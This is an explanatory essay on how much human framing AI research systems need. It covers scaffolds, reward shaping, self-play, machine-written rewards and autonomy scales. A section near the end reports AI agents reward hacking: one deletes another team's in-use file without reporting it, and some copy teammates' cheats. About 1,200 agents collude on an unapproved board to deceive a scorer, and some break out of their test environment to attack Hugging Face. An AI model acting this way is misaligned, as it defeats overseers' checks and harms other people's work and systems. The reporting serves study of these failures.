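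The amount of scaffolding a model needs to reach a given level of performance is more informative. The models in *Schema* scored at most 20.2% with the basic scaffold and needed a purpose-built system to get above 86%. GPT-6 Astra reached at least 96.7% on harder games with only its provider's general memory settings. These results are good evidence that the need for purpose-built scaffolds fell quickly in 2026, at least for this kind of game, while the benefit of a working memory remained large.

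Pokémon games show a similar change, though less rigorously. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* with a scaffold that extracted information from the game's memory and included helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. According to OpenAI's article on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol later finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of essentially the same adventure, with a scaffold that relied on vision alone. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so comparing these runs can't show how much each contributed. But GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without much of the representation that people had supplied to Gemini.

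One way a model can stop needing a scaffold is to do the scaffold's work itself. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and for predicting patrols.

Alternatively, a company can train the model to do what the scaffold did, which moves the human contribution into training. The ARC Prize Foundation gives the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Researchers first got GPT-3 to do this with a scaffold, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model.

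### Compute-equivalent gain

Scaffolds improve different tests by different amounts, so it is hard to compare a 5-point gain in mathematics with a 20-point gain in programming. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of a scaffold is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold:

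compute-equivalent gain = *C*′/*C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the training compute a model with the default scaffold would need to match the first model's score with the improved scaffold. Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 percentage points to a test score, and the improved scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 47%. The gain is 10^0.7, or about 5, so the improved scaffold raises the score as much as training with about five times the compute would.

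Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results for scaffolds, prompts, tools and other improvements made after a model's initial training. They estimated that most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The estimates were a useful warning to forecasters in 2023 that a model's abilities could keep growing after its initial training.

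The unit works less well for the comparisons of 2026. It requires a series of models that differ mainly in training compute, and companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models. Companies now often train models inside a scaffold, as OpenAI does with retained reasoning, so "the same model without the scaffold" may describe a system that nobody would build. Sometimes the factor doesn't exist. For example, no amount of training compute would let a model match the recorded human moves on its first attempt at a game whose rules it still has to discover. When the factor does exist, it depends on the default scaffold and may differ between small and large models.

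### Scaffolds written by AI

Hao and colleagues built ReCreate, a system in which an AI does much of the scaffold design. One agent, using GPT-5 mini, attempts a batch of practice problems. A second agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, searches the records of those attempts for why the first agent succeeded or failed, and proposes changes to the first agent's prompt, workflow, tools or memory. It then merges the proposals from the whole batch and drops those that apply to only one problem. About 20 practice problems per subject are enough to produce a scaffold, which the researchers then test on other problems.

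Over 13 test sets in software, data science, mathematics and digital assistance, ReCreate's scaffolds averaged 66.15%, against 60.05% for the best of three human-designed alternatives. The benefit varied greatly. On problems with NumPy, a library for numerical computing, they scored 77% against 64.5%. On Django they scored 60.19% against 58.77%, a difference of three problems out of 211.

The human-designed alternatives were general methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or criticize its own answer, rather than elaborate coding agents like those in the five-scaffold comparison. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can improve on a generic scaffold with a few dozen practice problems. It doesn't show that an AI can beat scaffolds designed by the best human specialists.

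The quality of the AI designer mattered. Scaffolds that GPT-5 mini both wrote and used did worse than human-designed ones in most subjects. Opus 4.5 could improve scaffolds for itself, so the benefit did not come only from a strong model advising a weaker one. Experience also mattered, since scaffolds based only on an initial description of the subject did very badly in every subject except mathematics.

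People still chose the practice problems, supplied the programs that marked the answers, and decided which parts of a scaffold the AI could edit. They also wrote the starting scaffold, which for Django already included instructions for the agent to locate the relevant files, analyse the code, make the change, verify it and submit it. The basic method of fixing a bug therefore came from people.

ReCreate's finished Django scaffold forbids the agent from looking at test files, but a note that ReCreate saved in the agent's memory recommends running the specific tests named in a file of expected tests. If the agent can open such a file, part of any improvement could come from seeing how its work is graded rather than from better programming.

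Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, use "scaffold" for something else: hints that a student model sees during training and loses before the final test. The hints solve a problem with learning by trial and error. In the training methods they use, the student attempts each task several times and learns from the difference between its successes and failures. If it always fails or always succeeds, it learns nothing from that task. With a chance *p* of success on each of *G* independent attempts, the probability of a mixed result is

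1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

With eight attempts, this probability is about 8% for a task that the student solves 1% of the time, and 99% for one that it solves half the time. A hint that makes a hard task easier can therefore make it useful to a student that would otherwise learn almost nothing from it.

AutoScaffold has a teacher model, GPT-5.5, write most of these hints. Every ten training steps, the teacher examines the student's attempts, diagnoses the failures and revises its hints. In simulated household tasks, for instance, the student often put away only one object when the task called for two, so the teacher wrote a strategy for finding and placing the second. Before using new hints on a type of task, AutoScaffold tests them on tasks kept out of training.

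In final tests without hints, students trained this way succeeded in 93.9% of the household tasks, compared with 86.7% after ordinary training. On questions that required searching for information, the figures were 46.1% and 42.1%. The improvement in mathematics was smaller, from 68.7% to 70.1%, about the same as the 70.0% achieved with hint levels designed by people. The teacher still saved human work, because nobody had to plan a schedule of hints.

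Bad hints hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the tests of new advice, success on the household tasks fell to 79.8%, well below the result of ordinary training. A fixed set of published strategies did slightly worse. An AI's ability to write plausible advice was not enough. The advice had to be tested, which was possible only because people had supplied tasks with a definite measure of success. People also described each subject, limited how often the student received the general advice, and set the teacher to start withdrawing it once the student succeeded more than half the time on its own. In mathematics, the hints for individual problems were the opening parts of existing reference solutions.

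AutoScaffold also shows a weakness in measuring framing dependence by removing help at the final test. The student trains with hints but no longer has them by then, so this method would miss their contribution to its ability. Researchers can detect that contribution only by training a second student without hints, as Zhang and colleagues did with small models. For the largest models, a second training run would usually be far too expensive.

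## Who defines success

AutoScaffold relied on a definite measure of success to test its hints. All reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, also relies on such a measure. The system can learn the wrong behaviour even when the measure looks sensible.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to a road with four positions and a goal at the end:

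1. Each ordinary step costs 1 point, and the final step into the goal earns 100. The direct route from the first position has three ordinary steps and then the final one, for a total of 97.
2. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each ordinary step forward. The direct route now earns 106.
3. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. A rider that shuttles back and forth for long enough can therefore outscore one that goes straight to the goal.

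The designer meant the 3 points as advice about how to reach the goal, but the learning algorithm cannot distinguish advice from the goal.

### Advice that leaves the goal alone

The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 points for each step back. Shuttling then loses 2 points per round trip, as it did originally, and every route from the first position to the goal gets exactly 9 extra points, even if it doubles back.

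Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number that estimates how promising the state is. When the system moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ, the discount factor, is how much a point is worth if it arrives one step later. On the road, γ is 1 and the four potentials could be −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 at the goal.

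Adding up the extra rewards over *T* steps shows why this works:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that every policy (a rule for choosing actions) then gains the same constant, −Φ(*s*₀), from a given starting state. This can't change which policy is best. In tasks that end, designers get the same result by giving every final state a potential of zero.

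Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, except one that simply rescales all the rewards, can change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the task.

The ideal potential is the true long-run value of each state, which would make learning easy. People rarely know this value but can often estimate it. In one experiment Klassen presents, a program had to cross a grid on which each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial value estimates.

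This makes shaping unusually easy to separate from the rest of the human contribution. The original reward specifies the goal, while the potential adds what people know about how to reach it. Engineers can remove the potential without changing the goal and measure how much longer training takes. But the guarantee covers only the best possible policy, which a learner may not find in the time available. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a learner without shaping may never reach it.

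### How specialists write rewards

Most designers don't use the safe form. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The researchers then watched 30 people do it. The participants had to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. It had to keep eating to avoid hunger, it could not eat while thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards. One participant chose these:

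| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the rewards look reasonable, with the highest for the best state and the lowest for the worst. An agent at the water can collect 0.3 on nearly every step, whereas a trip to the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1.0 per step.

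53% of the participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. Of their rewards, 83% worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but they often failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues traced the failures mainly to how participants thought about rewards. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that an agent adds up rewards over time. They could have avoided the problem by giving 1 point for every step without hunger, which all the available algorithms could learn from, but 97% added hints instead.

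Participants also tuned their rewards to a particular algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed with them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07.

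Ablations can overstate a component's value when engineers have tuned the reward to the complete system. Removing any component may then hurt performance just because the reward no longer fits.

The study used one simple grid, gave people an hour and recruited mostly students, so the 53% figure may not apply to professional projects. Professionals have more time, but their goals are usually much harder to write down than "don't be hungry".

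### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Board games avoid much of this difficulty because their rules already say who has won. That let researchers at DeepMind remove other kinds of human framing from their game-playing programs while the definition of success stayed almost the same. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the series as the removal of one limitation after another:

| Program | What people stopped supplying | Result |
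|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Nothing yet: it learned first from human experts' moves and used some hand-designed Go features | First program to beat a Go world champion |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-designed features | Beat AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Design choices specific to Go | Beat leading chess and shogi programs, and AlphaGo Zero by 60–40 |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, for use in planning | Matched AlphaZero's strength and set a record across 57 Atari video games |

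AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), a US engineering college. Its developers still gave it the legal moves in each position, the conditions for ending a game and the scoring rule.

They had also used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this from AlphaZero because it isn't true of chess. Their learning method was general, with nearly all the settings the same for the three games, but they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

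MuZero learned its own substitute for the rules. It converts a position into a list of numbers, then predicts how that list would change after a possible move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict the immediate reward, the move to play and the eventual result. The numbers did not have to correspond to pieces on a board. The program that ran the games and reported who had won still used the real rules.

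The programs played no worse without human games and Go-specific design, so their dependence on that knowledge was zero or even negative. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing the knowledge, because each version changed several things at once. Computing power also replaced some of the knowledge. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized processors just to generate AlphaZero's practice games.

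That replacement worked because a computer can score a finished game in almost no time. A person taking one minute to score each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would have needed about 82,000 hours, or 41 years of full-time work.

People still chose the game and what counted as winning. AlphaZero and MuZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose a chess program can take a certain draw or try an attack that wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise. With these rewards, the attack is worth −0.2 on average, so the draw is better. In a tournament that gives 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the attack is worth 1.2 points on average and the draw only 1. The best move therefore depends on the rewards people chose, even when the position and the rules of chess are the same.

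### Rewards that machines write

Machines can now write reward functions too. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, the language model GPT-4 read a simulator's code and a short description of a robot task, then wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a robot with each, gave GPT-4 the results and prompted it for better versions, usually for five rounds. Its reward functions outperformed those written by human specialists on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%.

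Eureka was an early sign that language models could take over the job of writing rewards, which specialists find hard. Part of its advantage may have come from testing more rewards, since it could try 80 in one search, while the participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four each. GPT-4 wrote the rewards, but Eureka chose the best one using a measure of success that people had written for each task.

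Hints from a language model can go wrong the same way the bicycle reward did. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that the rewards its language models wrote aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. For instance, a bonus that repeats at every step can reward an agent for putting off finishing. One solution is to let the machine choose only the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that can interpret images. Wrong estimates from the model may slow learning but can't change which policy is best. *PGPO* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that work over many steps and estimates the potentials from statistics on the agents' own attempts.

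All of these methods assume that somebody has already defined the goal. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August, start earlier, with a task described in ordinary language. For a car journey, their method works like this:

1. List the objectives and keep asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways of saving time.
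2. Find something measurable for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.
3. Remove redundant measurements. If one thing causes another, measuring the cause can be enough, and an algorithm finds the cheapest sufficient set.
4. Set the weights by asking somebody to choose between imaginary trips.

To see how the last step works, suppose only time and money matter and a minute is worth between $0 and $2 to the passenger. The first question might be whether the passenger would pay $10 to save ten minutes. A "yes" means a minute is worth at least $1. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven questions narrow it to less than 2 cents. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

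This is better than guessing four numbers, because people are better able to compare whole trips than to assign points to single moments. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the weights. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk as a measure of collisions, and a car that knocks over a cyclist at low speed might barely register on either. They recognize that a system can exploit a single measure and recommend using several different ones, but someone still has to notice which measures are missing.

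A person or an algorithm can make the choices in step 4. If a language model also listed the objectives, machines could carry out the whole procedure. The resulting reward function would be consistent, but whether it was right would depend on how accurately the language model represented what people wanted.

### Systems that set their own exercises

AlphaZero generated its own practice games, but always of a game that people had chosen. Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) went a step further by having a language model invent its own exercises:

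1. The model writes a short computer program and an input for it.
2. Python, a standard programming language, runs the program and records the output.
3. The model tries to solve an exercise in which one part is missing. It might have to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. A correct solution earns a reward. The model also earns a reward for setting the exercise, equal to 1 minus the success rate, or nothing if every attempt fails.

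The model receives a reward of 0.75 for setting an exercise that it solves a quarter of the time, and no reward for setting a trivial or impossible one. People supplied no training exercises, yet the model did better overall on mathematics and programming tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of examples that people had prepared.

People supplied the three forms of exercise, the rule for rewarding them and a starting model trained on human writing. Most importantly, they supplied Python, which determined the right answers. Running code in Python doesn't show whether an exercise is worth solving, so Absolute Zero used difficulty as a substitute. Difficulty is a good enough criterion for practice, but it would be a poor way to choose research problems, since many hard questions have answers that nobody needs.

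R-Zero, a successor from later in 2025, has no independent checker. One copy of a model sets mathematics questions and another answers each one several times, with the most common answer counting as correct. The models improved, but the researchers estimate that as the questions became harder, the share of these majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

### What a cheap checker makes possible

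In mathematics, the usual checker is a program such as Lean, which tests every step of a formal proof against a small set of logical rules. In programming, it is usually a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the results the code should produce. Both can grade an answer without a person, so a system can make a huge number of attempts and keep the few that pass.

The checker's reliability matters a great deal when most attempts fail. Suppose a system makes 100,000 attempts and only 100 are correct. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer will return just those 100. One that accepts 1% of wrong answers will also return 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of what it accepts will be wrong. Lean is close to the first kind, while test suites are often closer to the second, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

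This helps explain why mathematicians could accept Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is far too long for anyone to read. They could focus on whether the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis.

Checkers can also provide guidance on intermediate steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises with each correct step of a proof and collapses at the first error. Lean can locate that error, so nobody has to mark the steps by hand.

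Many fields have nothing like this. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's follow-up study, testing one research idea took a specialist more than 100 hours. At that rate, testing 4.9 million ideas, one for each of AlphaGo Zero's games, would take about half a billion hours.

When checking is this hard, developers use an easier substitute. They may train a model to predict which answers people prefer, have another AI grade the work, or measure something that usually accompanies success, as when the makers of a healthcare algorithm used cost as a measure of illness. These substitutes can be good enough for a few attempts, but they become less reliable under heavy optimization, because a system that searches for high scores will also find answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

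### Passing the check and missing the goal

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The problem is old. EURISKO won its tournaments partly by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Reward hacking is also hard to measure, because whoever looks for it needs a better idea of the goal than the original checks captured. Efroni plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

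The security company Gray Swan, which runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

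The stated goal was to free up space, but the intended goal also included leaving other people's work alone. Somebody could add a rule about files in use, but there would always be other things nobody had thought to mention.

Google DeepMind (2020) attributed such behaviour to the way people specify tasks and not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. This was fair for systems whose only information about a task was its reward. Gray Swan's results suggest that the explanation is now incomplete, because models given the same scenarios cheated at very different rates. Modern language models have learned a lot about what people usually want, and some act on that knowledge much more reliably than others. People have less framing to do when they use a model that cheats less, because they can leave more unsaid. The exact rates are uncertain, though, and Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence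 interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

How people describe success also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted raised the figure to 94%. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A better checker can therefore keep bad work out of the final result without teaching the other agents what the task was for.

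The same thing can happen outside a planned experiment. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some of the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The scorer could mark answers but had no rule for agents that tried to deceive it.

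## Measuring human direction across whole projects

Developers could retrain a Go program without human games, but nobody can rerun a year-long research project without its human direction. Researchers therefore use weaker methods to estimate how much people directed such a project. They place it on a scale of autonomy, ask participants about each stage, estimate the share of tasks that AI led, or count what the project produced.

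### Four scales of autonomy

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, proposes six levels for machines that do science:

| Level | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
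| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Control the research and step in repeatedly |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates its model | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms smaller questions within a broad field and tests them | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

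Up to level 3, people choose the problem and set the range of possible experiments. The system decides which problems are important only at level 5. The scale therefore captures problem selection well, but the boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as a broad field. "Find the gene for this enzyme" belongs at level 3 and "study yeast" at level 4, but "find out how yeast handles nitrogen" could belong at either.

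An older scale covers automated machine learning (AutoML), software that builds predictive models with little expert help. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker et al., 2021) ranks such software on seven levels by which steps of the work it takes over, with fitting and comparing models low on the scale and formulating the task near the top. DoctorAgents would rank below task formulation, because people decided what to predict before its agents processed the intensive-care records. A scale like this assumes that machines take over the steps in a fixed order. A single level doesn't describe a language model well, because it can now suggest a dozen prediction tasks in a minute and still clean the data badly.

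Google DeepMind's scale for AI mathematics papers rates each result separately for autonomy and significance. Autonomy ranges from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work by AI, and significance ranges from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough. Aletheia's four new answers to Erdős problems would rate high for autonomy and low for significance. Separate ratings keep a trivial result from looking impressive just because the AI had no help. But the autonomy rating concerns who produced the mathematics, so it can be high even when a person posed the question.

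The fourth scale sets out how to credit AI. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper by Caparelli Piochi presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes four roles. A tool gets a mention in the methods section, an assistant gets an acknowledgement, a collaborator gets a structured statement of its contribution, and an autonomous discoverer gets a compulsory section of its own. The paper reserves authorship for people because only they can answer for the work. The scale treats autonomy, intellectual contribution and the opacity of the system's reasoning as rising together. The paper's own example of a tool, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, counts against this because it has no autonomy but made a large contribution by methods that are hard to inspect.

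Two discoveries show how far the scales can disagree. Adam, an earlier robot of King's, studied yeast genes. It chose experiments that would discriminate between hypotheses, carried them out and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. The other is the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Applying each scale's definitions gives roughly these ratings:

| Scale | Adam | Unit distance disproof |
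|---|---|---|
| King (0 to 5) | 3 | 1 |
| AutoML (seven levels), by analogy | Below task formulation | Below task formulation |
| Google DeepMind (two ratings) | Outside its field | Essentially autonomous, high significance |
| Caparelli Piochi (1 to 4) | 4 | 4 |

The disproof gets 1 out of 5 on King's scale because the model performed one bounded task that people had defined. It gets the top level on Caparelli Piochi's scale because the central finding came from the AI. Both ratings are valid, since a question posed by humans lowers a system's autonomy rating on King's scale but has little effect on Caparelli Piochi's.

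King anticipates part of this problem by insisting that people report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and scientific significance. An important discovery can come from a system at level 3, and one at level 5 can turn out results that are trivial or wrong. But in a comparison of systems, King calls Adam's discovery loop "fully autonomous", although people had restricted it to a narrow area of biology. Readers learn very little from the word "autonomous" unless the writer names the scale and the level.

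### Nine people rate their own project

A scale can also describe each stage of a project separately. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports on a small language model that a Chinese team built with AI agents involved throughout. Nine core contributors rated the agents' autonomy in 11 kinds of task, on five levels:

- **L1:** AI helps with individual steps.
- **L2:** AI carries out procedures that people specify.
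- **L3:** AI adapts routine work, but people approve decisions with serious consequences.
- **L4:** AI plans, acts and tries again within objectives that people set.
- **L5:** AI also identifies research objectives and coordinates work across stages.

The team then agreed on one level for each task, using the 99 ratings as a guide.

| Task | Range of ratings | Raters giving L4 or L5 (of 9) | Agreed level |
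|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentation and monitoring | L3–L5 | 8 | L4 |
| Deployment | L2–L4 | 8 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | L1–L4 | 7 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | L1–L4 | 6 | L3 |
| Operator design (code for basic computations) | L3–L4 | 6 | L3 |
| Managing computing resources | L2–L4 | 6 | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | L3–L4 | 1 | L3 |
| Data cleaning | L2–L3 | 0 | L3 |
| Training and inference frameworks | L2–L3 | 0 | L3 |
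| Model architecture | L1–L3 | 0 | L2 |
| Learning algorithms | L1–L3 | 0 | L2 |

The results are clearest at the two ends of the table. Almost everybody thought the agents could run experiments and deploy the model within set objectives, but nobody rated architecture or algorithm design above L3. This difference, which a single average for the project would have hidden, fits the idea that people keep more of the work of deciding what to try. But L4 assumes that people have set the objectives, so even the two highest-rated tasks began with people choosing the problem.

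The middle of the table shows how much the results depend on how ratings are turned into levels. For four tasks, most raters chose L4 but the team agreed on L3. By majority vote, six of the 11 tasks would have reached L4, instead of two. The reported share of tasks with high autonomy could therefore be 55% or 18%, based on the same 99 ratings.

The team's caution looks justified in at least one case. Seven of the nine raters rated model evaluation L4, but *ZGCM-1* also says that people had to settle disagreements and approve substantive changes to the team's main diagnostic test, because a model working alone could repeat its earlier assumptions. That fits the description of L3 better.

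Individual raters differed too. One contributor gave L4 or L5 to seven of the 11 tasks, and another gave those ratings to only two. They may have worked with the agents on different jobs, or had different ideas of what "routine" means. Having every contributor rate the same few recorded cases would help separate these explanations.

The levels also mix ability with permission, since an agent that must get approval for major changes is at L3 no matter how good its designs are. The ratings are useful evidence of how one team divided its work, but they don't measure how much worse the model would have been if people had left the architecture to the agents.

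### Disclosure by stage at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a conference that Stanford researchers organized in 2025, asked for papers with an AI system as the main author. Submitters had to disclose the AI's involvement in four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out experiments, analysing data and interpreting results, and writing. They rated each stage as at least 95% human, mostly human, mostly AI, or over 95% AI.

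Reporting AI involvement separately for each stage of the research is much more informative than giving one answer for a whole paper. For example, a paper might disclose a mostly human hypothesis, mostly AI experiments and over 95% AI writing. A reader could then see that people had largely chosen the question.

The categories are broad, though. "Hypothesis development", the most important stage for problem framing, is too broad because it includes both how the authors came to a topic and who proposed the specific idea. Suppose a person asks an AI for an idea about predicting hospital readmissions, and the AI proposes using the time of discharge. Both "mostly human" and "mostly AI" are defensible, because the person chose the problem and the AI chose the hypothesis.

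The percentages also have no stated unit, so a topic that a person chose in a minute could count for almost nothing compared with 200 pages of AI notes.

Authors may have emphasized the AI's part in their answers to make their paper fit a conference for AI scientists. The papers were also self-selected, because people whose AI systems needed constant help were less likely to submit one. The disclosures can show how people and AI divided the work in these projects, but not what a typical scientist could delegate.

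### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model does. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

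1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its July work records, messages on the chat service Slack, and other documents.
2. It organized them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks.
4. A separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

The levels came from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposed a list of over 60 tasks in AI development and a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Level 5 requires little or no human involvement. Claude did not reach level 5 on any of the work Anthropic measured, but over 90% of that work was at level 3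 or higher.

"Led" therefore doesn't mean that Claude decided what to do. A researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run had slowed down, and Claude might investigate, fix the fault and write a report. Claude would count as having led that work even though the researcher chose the problem and approved the fix.

The share of code that Claude writes is a different measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at over 80% of merged code in May 2026, and the company reported over 90% for September in a securities filing. If an engineer specifies each function and Claude types it, Claude's share of the code is 100%, but the task is only at level 2 or 3. A task can also be at level 4 without involving any code. So 26% and 90% don't conflict, and neither gives the human share of the problem framing, even when subtracted from 100%.

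The rise from under 1% to 26% is evidence of a large change, but its size depends partly on where level 4 begins. Since over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher and 26% was at level 4, at least 64% was at level 3. If much of that work was close to level 4, a small improvement in Claude could raise the share at level 4 from 26% to 60% or more. That share could also stay the same while Claude made great progress from level 2 to level 3.

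A simple count would also change if the tasks were divided differently. Suppose a project has four equal tasks and AI leads one of them, or 25%. If someone splits that task into four, AI leads four of seven, or 57%. Weighting tasks by hours would avoid this, but it would give very little weight to a ten-minute decision that determines the next six months of work.

For problem framing, it matters which tasks make up the 26%. Epoch AI gives "deciding what experiment to run next" as an example of a use that companies could track separately. If AI led those decisions, that would be much stronger evidence of independence from human framing than if it led the same amount of debugging. The ZGCM-1 ratings suggest that AI will lead debugging and similar work first, but they come from one small team, which is a weak guide to a much larger company.

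Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 400,000 programming sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This could be because experts frame problems better, but they may also bring different problems. The sessions ended before most of the rise to 26%, so the division of planning may have changed since.

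### Who rates the raters?

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and in Anthropic's version a Claude model judged work done by Claude. That model could overrate AI's part, perhaps because agents leave detailed logs while a researcher's key suggestion over lunch goes unrecorded. Human judges are biased too. In a study by He, Houde and Weisz, knowledge workers gave AI less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions.

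Even unbiased errors could distort the total, because far more work is just below level 4 than at it. Suppose the true figures are 20% at level 4 and 70% at level 3, and the judge puts one task in ten on the wrong side of the border. It would miss 2 points of level 4 work and wrongly add 7, for a total of 25%. But a judge that often made such errors would probably have given a figure of at least 1% for February, unless very little work was near the border then. Outsiders could check the judge's accuracy by rating a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor such measurements.

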